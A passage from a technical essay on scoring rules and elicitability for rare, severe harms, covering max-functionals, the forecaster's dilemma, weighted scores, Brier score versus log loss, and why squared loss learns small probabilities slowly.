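The heaviness of a tail behaves in the same way. For many natural hazards and financial losses, the probability of an outcome above x falls roughly like a power of x, and the tail index measures how fast it falls. Suppose this probability is x⁻³ for one kind of accident and x⁻¹·⁵ for another, and only 1% of accidents are of the second kind. Beyond a severity of about 21, most accidents are of the second kind, and the share of the first kind shrinks toward zero as severity increases. The exponent of the mixture is therefore −1.5, the larger of the two. (Some authors define the tail index so that a heavier tail has a smaller number. The mixture then has the smaller index, and the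 same results hold.) Brehmer and Strokorb show that every number that ranks distributions by tail heaviness is a max-functional. So is a common measure of how strongly two quantities, such as wind and rain, tend to be extreme together.

Max-functionals pass Osband's test, because the larger of two equal values is that same value, so ruling them out takes a different argument. Suppose L is a strictly consistent loss for T, and F₀ and F₁ are distributions with T(F₀) = t₀ and T(F₁) = t₁, where t₁ > t₀. Let D(λ) be the expected loss of reporting t₀ minus that of reporting t₁ when the outcome comes from F₁ with probability λ and from F₀ otherwise.

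- At λ = 0, t₀ is the correct report, so D is negative.
- At λ = 1, t₁ is the correct report, so D is positive.
- Expected losses under a mixture are weighted averages, so D follows a straight line between these two points and is still negative for small positive λ.

But the true value is t₁ for every positive λ, so D should be positive there. This is a contradiction, and no such loss exists. (The same argument covers properties with only finitely many values, which matters for yes-or-no judgements.)

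The pinball loss illustrates the proof. Let F₀ be the certainty of no harm and F₁ the certainty of harm of 1,000. The better report is 0 until λ reaches 0.01 with α = 0.99, or 0.0005 with α = 0.9995. Raising α moves this crossing point towards zero, but it stays above zero for any α below 1.

At α = 1, the loss is the amount by which the outcome exceeds the report, so every report at or above the largest possible outcome has an expected loss of zero. Ziegel noted the mirror image for the smallest possible outcome. This loss can therefore recover the set of all safe upper bounds, but it scores a tight bound the same as an absurdly high one.

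### Why more reports don't help

Brehmer and Strokorb also prove that max-functionals have infinite elicitation complexity, if the reports meet three conditions:

- each report is elicitable on its own;
- the reports change continuously as one distribution is gradually mixed into another;
- the possible combinations of reports fill a region with as many dimensions as there are reports, which excludes redundant ones.

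The result then holds whenever the max-functional has no highest value among the distributions considered, for example when harm has no upper limit. If the region of possible reports also contains none of its boundary points, the result holds for every max-functional that isn't constant.

In outline, the proof starts with two distributions for which only the first report differs, and gradually mixes one into the other. The first report moves from one value to the other while, by Osband's condition, the remaining reports stay fixed. The max-functional stays at the larger of its two values throughout. Repeating this for each report shows that the max-functional must be constant within a small box of possible reports. Mixing in a small amount of a distribution with a much larger maximum changes the reports so little that they remain in the box, but the true maximum jumps, so the reports can't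 determine it.

The conditions exclude some cases. If severity can only be 0, 1 or 1,000, two probabilities determine the whole distribution, including its maximum. But the maximum depends on whether the probability of 1,000 is exactly zero or just tiny, which is hard to tell from a trained model's approximate outputs.

### Reporting the whole distribution

A forecaster could instead report the whole distribution, and the user could read off its maximum. This works in principle with a strictly proper scoring rule, but Brehmer and Strokorb show why it is of little use in practice.

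Write S(P, Q) for the expected score of reporting P when Q is true. Let G be the true distribution and F a far worse one. A forecaster reports the mixture M = λF + (1 − λ)G, which contains a slight admixture of F. If M were true, reporting M would be at least as good as reporting G:

(1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, F) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, F)

If F were true, reporting F would be at least as good as reporting M, so S(F, F) ≤ S(M, F). Combining the two inequalities gives

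S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The left side is the regret of the wrong forecast. The bracket on the right is fixed, so the regret goes to zero as λ does, while the maximum of the forecast stays at the maximum of F.

Suppose no harm is possible, but a forecaster gives a probability of one in a billion to a harm of a million. Under the CRPS, the bracket is a million, so the regret is at most about 0.001, and the actual regret is far smaller. The opposite mistake, leaving out the disaster, is more dangerous. If M is true and the forecaster reports G, the regret is at most λ times the bracket, by the same two facts.

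These bounds hold for every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores. Log loss can fall outside this group because it is infinite when an event occurs that the forecaster gave probability zero.

### Two questions about disasters

The largest possible harm is a max-functional, while the chance of harm above a given level is an exceedance probability, which squared loss on a yes-or-no target recovers. The two properties respond very differently to a rare disaster. Suppose an otherwise harmless action has a probability λ of causing harm of 1,000. The probability of harm above 100 is then λ, so it falls smoothly to zero as λ does. The largest possible harm stays at 1,000 for every positive λ and drops to 0 only when λ is 0.

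| Property | Action A | Action B | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of severity above 100 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 99.95% quantile | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expectile with τ = 0.99 | 1 | about 90 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 999 | 2 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Largest possible severity, if harm has no upper limit | 1 | 1,000 | no finite number is enough |

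People who ask how bad things can get may be satisfied with a high quantile or an expected shortfall. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that statisticians often estimate a tail index only as a step towards one of these, and both have suitable losses.

Another approach is to keep an elicitable property but allow for errors in the assumed distribution. Miao and Pesenti (2024), in *Robust Elicitable Functionals*, choose the report that minimises the worst-case expected loss over distributions within a certain distance of a baseline. Their measure of distance excludes any distribution that gives positive probability to an event with zero probability under the baseline. The method therefore guards against underestimating a disaster's probability only if the baseline gives that disaster some probability.

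### The forecaster's dilemma

People sometimes judge forecasters by the disasters that happened. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

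*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this way of judging favours bad forecasts. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a signal with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster sees the signal and makes ideal use of it. A second ignores it and always reports the overall distribution. A third, the extremist, sees the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

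| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all cases but the best when only the highest 5% of outcomes count. This effect disappears if the signal is strong compared with the noise, because the ideal forecaster then predicts the extreme outcomes well, but disasters are rarely that predictable.

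A yes-or-no event makes the cause plain. If only cases with a disaster count, the squared loss is always (r − 1)², and the best report is r = 1 every time. Giving disasters extra weight has a milder version of the same effect. If errors count w times as much when a disaster occurs, the expected loss is wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², and the best report is

r = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and w = 100, this is 0.091, or 91 times the true probability. A user who knows w can recover p from the report, but one who reads the report as a probability will greatly overestimate p.

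In general, multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome makes it improper. The weighted score's expected value is lowest when the reported density is proportional to w(y) times the true density. Similarly, Gneiting shows that for point forecasts, squared error weighted by w(Y) recovers E[Y w(Y)] / E[w(Y)] instead of the mean. If the weight is the severity, the report that minimizes expected loss for action B is 1,000, although its mean severity is 1.

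Grouping cases by the forecast causes no such problem. An evaluator can do an ordinary calibration check by taking all the days on which a forecaster gave a high probability of flooding and counting how many floods followed.

### Weighted scores

There is a proper way to emphasise extremes, which is to keep every case and to put the weights on the levels of severity. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores at all levels, and its weighted version, from Gneiting and Ranjan, multiplies each of them by a weight w(u) first:

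∫ w(u)(F(u) − 1{y ≤ u})² du

Each Brier score is proper and applies to every case, including those without a disaster, so the weighted sum is proper too. If only levels above the top 5% mark count, the correct order is restored in the simulation: the ideal forecaster scores 0.018, the one who ignores the signal 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. But the score with these weights is not strictly proper, because forecasts that differ only below the mark get the same score.

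Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed a similar change to log loss. If the outcome is in the region of interest, their rule scores the forecaster on the density it reported at that outcome. Otherwise, the rule uses only the total probability the forecaster reported outside that region.

*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes losses for single-number forecasts that emphasise extreme values and stay consistent for the chosen property. Lerch and colleagues had seen no obvious repair of this kind for such forecasts. For the mean, one can use a Bregman loss with a function h that sets the weight on errors around each value and is zero below some level and positive above it. This loss penalises both missed disasters and false alarms.

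It is less clear how much weighted scores help to identify the better of two forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal distribution with an incorrect, heavier-tailed distribution. Tests based on ordinary log loss often identified the correct forecast better than tests based on weighted scores, even when the weights focused on the tail. A theorem by Neyman and Pearson explains much of this result. It shows that when one of two fully specified distributions is true, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods on all the data. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues, however, that an evaluator may care about only one region. A forecast that is good there and poor elsewhere can still be useful, and a weighted score will show this where an ordinary score may not.

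However, weighting by severity does little to increase the light penalty for small errors in probability. For action B, counting only levels above 100, the true distribution has an expected weighted CRPS of 0.8991, compared with 0.9 for a forecast that rules out any harm.

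## How scoring rules weigh errors on small probabilities

Under every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event, the best forecast is the true probability. The rules differ in how heavily they penalise wrong forecasts, especially for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in ten thousand, a forecast of zero has almost no regret under squared loss and infinite regret under log loss.

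### The weight function

In Osband's argument, the slope of a Bregman loss at a report t came out as h(t)(t − y). A yes-or-no outcome y has mean p, so the expected loss has slope h(t)(t − p). Adding up this slope from the true probability p to the report r gives the regret. For probabilities, statisticians call h the weight function, and we write it as w:

regret = ∫ |t − p| w(t) dt, with t running between p and r

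Each level t between the true probability p and the reported probability adds its distance from p, multiplied by the weight at t, to the expected excess loss. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, credit this representation to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Savage (1971), and its most general form to Schervish (1989).

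The table compares four losses. Boosting combines many simple models into one, and Buja and colleagues converted its usual loss into a scoring rule for probabilities. The Itakura–Saito loss is the volatility loss from earlier, with φ(t) = −log t. The last column gives the total weight between 0.0001 and 0.001 divided by the total weight between 0.1 and 0.5.

| Loss | Weight w(t) | Weight on small probabilities relative to middling ones |
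|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 2 | 0.002 |
| Log loss | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 1.05 |
| Boosting loss | 1/(2(t(1 − t))^1.5) | 26 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1/t² | 1,125 |

### Thresholds for action

The weights also have a practical meaning in decisions about precautions. Suppose a harm has probability p and costs 1, and a precaution that fully prevents it costs t. Going without the precaution costs p on average, so someone who knows p will take it if p is above t. This threshold is the price of the precaution as a share of the cost of the harm. For a $1 precaution against a $1,000 loss, the threshold is 0.001.

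Suppose people with many different thresholds act on the report r instead of p. A person makes the wrong choice only if her threshold t lies between p and r, and that choice costs |t − p| more than the right one. The regret is the sum of these extra costs, weighted by w(t). Ehm and colleagues interpret the thresholds as ratios of cost to loss.

Squared loss weights all thresholds equally, so only 0.1% of its weight falls on thresholds below 0.001. Half falls on thresholds above 0.5, which apply when a precaution costs more than half as much as the harm, as few precautions against disasters do.

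Squared loss spreads its weight evenly across decision thresholds, which fits badly even in ordinary medicine. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries named thresholds between 5% and 40% for choosing advanced surgery. Squared loss puts 35% of its weight in this range and 60% above it.

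Log loss has infinite total weight, so such percentages don't exist for it. Near zero, it gives roughly equal weight to every tenfold range of thresholds, so those between 0.0001 and 0.001 count about as much as those between 0.001 and 0.01.

An evaluator who knows the relevant threshold can choose a weight function concentrated around it. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring and expect it to help most with models too simple to match the true probabilities, such as linear models, because such a model can't be accurate everywhere and the weights determine where its errors fall.

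The most extreme tailoring puts all the weight on one threshold. If that threshold is 0.5, the loss counts wrong yes-or-no classifications. This loss is proper but not strictly proper. For an event with probability 0.001, every report below 0.5 has the same expected loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor a report of 0.001 over one of 0.4.

### Regret for a one-in-ten-thousand event

The next table gives the regret of three reports when p = 0.0001. For comparison, the last column gives the regret of reporting 0.6 for a common event with p = 0.5. Multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which reports it favours, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

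| Loss | Report 0 | Report 0.00001 | Report 0.001 | Report 0.6 when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.010 |
| Log loss | infinite | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.020 |
| Boosting loss | infinite | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | infinite | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.016 |

When the true probability is 0.0001, a tenfold overestimate has 100 times the regret of a tenfold underestimate under squared loss, because the overestimate is off by 0.0009 and the underestimate by only 0.00009. A report of zero is only slightly worse than a report of 0.00001.

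Log loss gives a tenfold overestimate of a small probability 4.8 times the regret of a tenfold underestimate. A report would have to be about 2,200 times too low to have the same regret as one that is ten times too high. Log loss is known for punishing forecasters who understate a risk, and this is true of a report of exactly zero, which has infinite expected loss if the event is possible. The Itakura–Saito loss reverses the order, giving the tenfold underestimate 4.8 times the regret of the overestimate.

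*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains this pattern with weights of the form 1/t^α. Squared loss has α = 0 (apart from a constant factor) and the Itakura–Saito loss has α = 2. For small probabilities, log loss behaves like α = 1 and boosting loss like α = 1.5.

For a report m times too high, substituting t = pu in the integral gives a regret of

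p^(2 − α) × ∫ (u − 1)u^(−α) du, with u running from 1 to m

For a report m times too low, making the same substitution and then replacing u with 1/u gives the same formula, except that the exponent inside the integral is α − 3 instead of −α. The two exponents, and therefore the two regrets, are equal when α = 1.5. Overestimating by a given factor produces more regret than underestimating by that factor when α is below 1.5, and less when α is above 1.5. The factor of 4.8 appears in both rows because the α values for log loss and the Itakura–Saito loss are equally far from 1.5, on opposite sides.

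These comparisons measure errors as ratios, and the result changes if we measure them as differences. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, of two forecasts with equal absolute errors in opposite directions, log loss gives a lower expected loss to the less certain one, which for a rare event is the higher one. If p = 0.001, the regret under log loss is 0.00019 for a report of 0.0005 and 0.00009 for a report of 0.0015. But a report of 0.002, which is twice p, has a regret of 0.00031, more than the report of 0.0005, which is half of p. Whether log loss favours caution therefore depends on whether errors are measured as differences or as ratios.

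The factor p^(2 − α) shows how quickly the regret under each loss shrinks as events become rarer. If the true probability and the report both become ten times smaller, the regret falls by a factor of 100 under squared loss and about 10 under log loss, and it doesn't change under the Itakura–Saito loss. Reporting 0.00001 when the true probability is 0.0001 produces about a millionth of the regret of the error in the last column under squared loss, and about 1/150 under log loss. Log loss is therefore far more sensitive to rare events than squared loss, but it still gives them less weight than common ones.

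Madani (2024), in *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners*, prefers log loss for its sensitivity to errors on small probabilities. His learners assign probabilities to the possible next items in a stream. He argues that reporting 0.01 when the true probability is 0.05 can be a worse mistake than reporting 0.5 when it is 0.55, because a system that weighs rewards by their probabilities will underestimate the expected reward by a factor of five in the first case. Under squared loss, the second mistake is worse, with a regret of 0.0025 against 0.0016, but under log loss the first has about eight times the regret of the second.

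The Itakura–Saito loss treats a tenfold error the same way at every level of rarity, which is appealing for rare harms, but it has a serious drawback when the evaluator knows only whether the event happened. Apart from terms that don't depend on the report r, the loss is ln r + 1/r if the event happens and ln r if it doesn't. Since ln r falls without limit as r approaches zero, a forecaster who reports zero gets an infinitely good score on every test without an event. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by comparing estimates with reference probabilities they computed separately. Their shifted-power loss also keeps the penalty for a report of zero finite.

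### Jewson's objection to the Brier score

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the score because it ranks the wrong forecasts higher. In his first example, an event has a probability of 1/10, one forecaster always says 0 and another always says 1/4. The first does better, with an expected Brier score of 0.1 against 0.1125. Jewson calls the first forecast a disaster, since it rules out something that happens in one case out of ten, while the second is roughly right. With p = 1/1000, a forecast of 0 (regret 0.000001) likewise scores better than one of 1/400 (regret 0.00000225).

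Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that when an event's true probability p is below 1/2, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 2p. They use the example of p = 0.001, which is comparable to what seismologists estimated for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. At that probability, a forecaster who called the earthquake impossible would have a better expected score than one who gave it a probability of 0.0025.

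Jewson's explanation is that people compare small probabilities by their ratio, while the Brier score compares them by their difference. He recommends ranking forecasts by their likelihood, the probability they gave to the full set of observed outcomes. This is equivalent to ranking them by total log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the likelihood.

The usual reply is that the honest forecast of 1/1000 has a better expected score than either of the two wrong ones, so a forecaster who knows the true probability has no reason to say 0. The central property of the Brier score therefore still holds, and the objection concerns only how the score ranks two wrong forecasts.

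Proper scoring rules also agree on many such pairs. Ehm and colleagues show that if two reports err on the same side of the true value, no proper rule gives the closer one a worse expected score. For a single event, proper rules can rank two reports in opposite orders only when one report is too low and the other too high, as in Jewson's examples.

Whether 0 or 1/400 is the more useful forecast depends on the decisions people will base on it. Suppose again that p = 0.001, and that a precaution costs 1/2000 of the harm it prevents. The precaution is worth taking, but people will take it only if they hear 1/400. If it costs 1/500 of the harm, it isn't worth taking, and people who hear 1/400 will waste money on it. The Brier score gives 0 the better score because it weights all cost-to-harm ratios equally, and the forecast of 1/400 misleads people over a wider range of them (0.001 to 0.0025)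 than the forecast of 0 does (0 to 0.001).

Jewson anticipates part of this. He accepts that users who know their decision in advance should judge forecasts by the results of that decision, and says that his argument is about users who don't. But even a general-purpose score gives some decisions more importance than others, because every proper score has a weight function. Log loss has a different weight function, which seems the more sensible choice for harms that are thousands of times as costly as their prevention, since the thresholds that matter are then below 0.001. Serafini and colleagues similarly conclude that the choice of score should reflect the task, and suggest log loss for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

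The objection is stronger when forecasters can't report the exact probability. Suppose they must give whole percentages and the true probability is 0.4%. The best available report is 0% under the Brier score and 1% under log loss. A model that can't represent the right probability for every case is limited in a similar way, and squared loss will often push its estimates towards zero.

Log loss doesn't always give the better score to the forecast that Jewson prefers, either. The nonzero forecast has the higher likelihood only in samples where the event occurs, although he writes that this holds in every sample. With p = 1/1000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent cases contain no event. The forecast of 0 then has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible, and beats both the forecast of 1/400 and the honest forecast of 1/1000.

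### Low Brier scores and calibration

If an event occurs in 0.1% of cases, a forecaster who always says 0 gets a Brier score of 0.001. One who always says 2%, 20 times the true rate, gets 0.0014. Both scores are far below the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%, so people may take either one as a sign of an excellent model.

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, discusses five common errors of this kind in clinical research:

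- a score of 0 means that the model is perfect;
- the model with the lower score is always better;
- a low score indicates good calibration;
- a score close to that of always predicting the average risk means that the model is useless;
- reasonable predictions can't score worse than that.

All five leave out the fact that the score depends on the true probabilities and on chance, not only on the quality of the predictions. If an event has probability p, a prediction of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is small for rare events and large when p is near 1/2. A score of 0 requires every prediction to be 0 or 1 and to match the outcome. In practice, a score of 0 suggests an error in the analysis or, with a rare harm, a test in which the harm never occurred.

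Hoessly uses simulations based on an American health survey to demonstrate the problem. About 7% of the participants had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Predictions that gave everyone's true probability of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168, while predictions that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by ten percentage points had a median score of 0.064. The badly calibrated predictions scored better because osteoporosis is rarer and easier to predict.

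The Brier score can also fail to reveal poor calibration when two sets of predictions are compared on the same data. In another simulation, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. One set of predictions was 0.1 too high for everyone, and the other was 0.1 too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, but the average prediction was about 9.5 percentage points above the observed frequency in the first set and matched it in the second. The regret depends only on each prediction's distance from the true probability, so errors that all go in the same direction incur no extra penalty.

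One common remedy is to divide the Brier score by the score of a forecaster who always states the average risk, and subtract the result from 1. This scaled score is 0 for that forecaster and 1 for perfect foresight. In the example with an event rate of 0.1%, a constant forecast of 2% scores −0.36, which shows the overestimate clearly. A constant forecast of 0 scores −0.001, so a model that always predicts zero risk looks almost as good as one that always predicts the correct average.

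Hoessly still considers the Brier score reliable for comparing models on the same data if there are enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues say the same of the Brier score and log loss, and recommend checking calibration separately with a plot of predicted against observed frequencies. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, they found 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. The calibration plot showed that ADNEX understated the risk at almost every level, which a single overall score can't show.

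### The costs of log loss

The Brier score for a single forecast is never more than 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit. In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) considers this an advantage of log loss. She argues that people should probably not use a system that sometimes reports a zero probability of a tumour for a patient who has one, and that log loss ensures that they notice the problem.

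But if a system reports zero even once for an event that happens, its average loss is infinite, whether its other million forecasts are excellent or terrible. Recalibration may not fix this. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) fits a standard correction that rescales and shifts the log-odds of each forecast, and notes that a forecast of exactly 0 stays at 0 whatever the scale and shift.

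Human forecasters quite often give probabilities of 0% or 100%. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which studies predictions from the website Good Judgment Open, uses the Brier score and notes that log loss would require adjusting these answers first.

Log loss is also vulnerable to mislabelled outcomes. Suppose two forecasters are tested on harmless actions. One correctly puts the risk of harm at one in a billion, the other always says 0.001, and one action is mislabelled as harmful. Under log loss, the better forecaster needs about 13,800 correctly labelled cases to regain the lead, compared with about 2,000 under squared loss. If she had reported exactly zero, she would still need about 2,000 under squared loss but could never recover under log loss.

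Squared loss does not protect against mislabelled training data, though, because every strictly proper loss recovers the probability of the label, whether or not the label is correct. If the true risk is 0.0001 and annotators wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless cases as harmful, the ideal report under any such loss is about 0.0011, eleven times the true risk.

A simple way to limit the penalties is to raise every report below some minimum to that minimum before computing the log loss. With a minimum of 0.001, the largest penalty when a harm occurs is 6.9. But reports of 0.0001 and 0 then receive the same score, so training on this loss no longer gives a model a reason to distinguish a risk that small from no risk.

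Madani uses a more elaborate version because new items keep appearing in his streams, and a learner can't give a positive probability to an item it has never seen. His rule treats sufficiently rare items as noise and scores the learner on the total probability it leaves for them. He shows that the rule is approximately proper, but acknowledges that squared loss is bounded and symmetric without these changes.

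## Why rare events are hard to learn under any loss, and harder under squared error

A model learns how likely a rare event is mainly from the few cases in which it happens. Changing the loss doesn't add such cases, so log loss also needs a lot of data. But the loss determines how strongly each one affects training, and under squared loss the effect is very weak when the predicted probability is already close to zero.

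### How many trials it takes

Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if the event never happens, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. The bound is 0.003 after 1,000 trials without an event and 0.0001 after 30,000.

The average squared loss on a test set takes longer still to expose a report of 0. In a trial with outcome y, the report of 0 does worse than the true probability p by

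(0 − y)² − (p − y)² = 2py − p²

The mean of this difference is the regret, p². Its standard deviation is about 2p√p, because y has a standard deviation of about √p. The average difference over n trials is therefore √(np)/2 standard errors above zero, which reaches two standard errors when np = 16. When p = 0.0001, this takes 160,000 trials.

With fewer trials, a report of 0 often scores better than the true probability p. If the event happens K times in n trials, the total Brier score for reporting 0 minus the total for reporting p is 2pK − np². Lower scores are better, so reporting 0 does better whenever K is below np/2. In 50,000 trials with p = 0.0001, the expected number of events is five. If two or fewer happen, a forecaster who called the event impossible gets a better Brier score than one who gave the true probability.

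Under log loss, one event refutes a report of 0, but it takes 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Log loss has a much smaller advantage over squared error for reports that are too low but not zero. The table gives the number of trials after which the expected difference in loss between a report and the true probability is two standard errors. For log loss and a report of 0, it instead gives the 30,000 trials above.

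| Report when p = 0.0001 | Squared loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | 200,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.00005 | 640,000 | 520,000 |

All of these numbers grow in proportion to 1/p as the event becomes rarer.

They also apply only when both reports are scored on the same outcomes, which cancels most of the chance variation. If each report had its own test set, distinguishing a report of 0 from a report of p by squared loss would take about 8/p³ trials, or 8 trillion for p = 0.0001. Hoessly's simulations show how much a single score varies by chance. With 300 patients, perfect predictions of osteoporosis had Brier scores between 0.037 and 0.074 in 95% of runs, and predictions that were ten percentage points too high had scores between 0.050 and 0.080.

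If a model reports the same probability in every case, both losses are lowest on the training data when that probability equals the observed frequency of the event. If the event's true probability is 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that it never occurs in 10,000 training cases, and both losses are then lowest at a reported probability of 0.

Most models also use information about each case. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, studies models that add up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of the event. When events are rare, the variance of the estimated weights falls as the number of events grows, rather than as the total number of cases grows. Someone with 100 events in a million cases could discard all but a few thousand of the cases without events and lose little precision, as long as they then corrected the model for the discarded cases. Copying the events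 adds no information, and Wang proves that it can make the estimates less precise.

### Gradients near zero

Training reaches a report in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the slope, or gradient, of the loss. A model that outputs a probability usually computes a number z first, the logit, and converts it with the sigmoid function:

r = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The slope of r with respect to z is r(1 − r), which is close to zero when r is. From the weight functions above, the slope with respect to r is 2(r − p) for the expected squared loss and (r − p)/(r(1 − r)) for the expected log loss. Multiplying each by r(1 − r) gives the expected gradient on the logit:

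- squared loss: 2(r − p)r(1 − r)
- log loss: r − p

The factor r(1 − r) cancels under log loss, as *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) derives, so the gradient depends only on the error. The factor remains under squared loss. Suppose a model reports one in a million for an event whose probability is one in a thousand. The expected gradient is about 0.001 in size under log loss and 0.000000002 under squared loss, which is 500,000 times smaller. When the event happens, the logit rises by almost 1 times the learning rate under log loss, and by about 0.000002 times the learning rate under squared loss.

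If every step moves the logit by exactly the expected gradient, raising the report from one in a million to 0.0005 takes about 6,900 steps under log loss and about 500 million under squared loss. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.002 takes about 700 steps under log loss and 97,000 under squared loss, so a model that starts too high may still overstate the risk if training stops early.

*A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) notes that in logistic regression, log loss is convex in the weights but squared loss is not. Gradient descent on squared loss can therefore become very slow in a flat region far from the minimum.

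The difficulty comes from combining squared loss with a sigmoid. Developers can avoid it by having the model output r directly, which makes the gradient 2(r − p) however small r is. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) removed the softmax, the final layer that turns outputs into probabilities and extends the sigmoid to many classes, and found that squared loss beat log loss on most of its classification tasks. But such a model can output values below 0 or above 1, and a classifier can choose the right label even when its small probabilities are inaccurate.

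Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, can also make up for a gradient that is small everywhere. They help less when rare and common cases share weights, because the common cases then determine the scale.

*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how fast a model learns K classes of different frequencies. In the simplest setting, the input reveals the class exactly, and the model starts by giving every class a probability of 1/K. It learns the classes in order, from the most to the least frequent. The time to learn a class with frequency π is roughly (log K)/π under log loss, but K/π under squared loss with a softmax. Under both losses, a class that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. With 1,000 classes, each class takes over 100 times as long to learn under squared loss as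 under log loss, ignoring constants.

They also tested the prediction for log loss on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They made some of its 1,000 classes much rarer than others and trained a linear classifier on features from an existing network. The classifier again learned the rarer classes later, and the delay was slightly longer than the theory predicts. A class ten times rarer took about 15 times as long to learn.

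### Cases that share a model

A model with unlimited capacity could learn every case separately, but real models must use the same weights for many cases. Errors on rare cases add almost nothing to the average loss.

Suppose a model predicts two events in every case but can learn only one more distinction. The first event has a probability of 0.51 in half of the cases and 0.49 in the other half. The second is a harm with a probability of 0.01 in one case out of a thousand and 0.0001 in the rest. If the model doesn't learn to distinguish the cases for an event, it reports that event's average probability, which for the harm is about 90 times too low in the dangerous cases.

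| Distinction learned | Reduction in average squared loss | Reduction in average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 or 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Dangerous or ordinary case | 0.0000001 | 0.00004 |

Under squared loss, learning the trivial distinction reduces the loss about 1,000 times as much as learning the important one. Under log loss, it reduces the loss only about six times as much. Regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights, also favours learning the trivial distinction. If learning to recognise the dangerous cases increased the penalty by 0.000001, it would still lower the sum of loss and penalty under log loss, but not under squared loss.

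Tsiolis and colleagues also limit the model's capacity by compressing its inputs to the m directions with the most variation, which belong to the m most frequent classes. The model then never learns the other classes, and its probability for each of them stays at 1/K however long training lasts. This happens even under log loss, so switching to log loss doesn't make up for limited capacity.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the same problem for models of a network's inner workings. A feature that represents lethality might be very informative about the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for describing typical behaviour, so learning it would barely reduce a loss averaged over typical inputs.

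### Probability estimates under class imbalance

Data are imbalanced when one outcome is much rarer than the other. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) simulated 1,000 cases with 500 inputs each and found that the classifier became more overconfident as one class became rarer.

Wallace and Dahabreh reported in 2012 that models underestimate the probability of the rare class even when their overall calibration looks good. They proposed computing the Brier score separately for cases with and without the event, as described in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). The separate scores show errors that the overall average hides, but the score for cases with the event is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. It penalizes low reported probabilities, even though these can be perfectly calibrated if the event was unpredictable.

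Many practitioners respond to imbalance by resampling the data until both outcomes are about equally common. They drop cases without the event, copy cases with it, or use SMOTE, which creates artificial cases with the event by interpolating between real ones. Resampling inflates the model's probabilities for the rare outcome, just as extra weight on disasters does.

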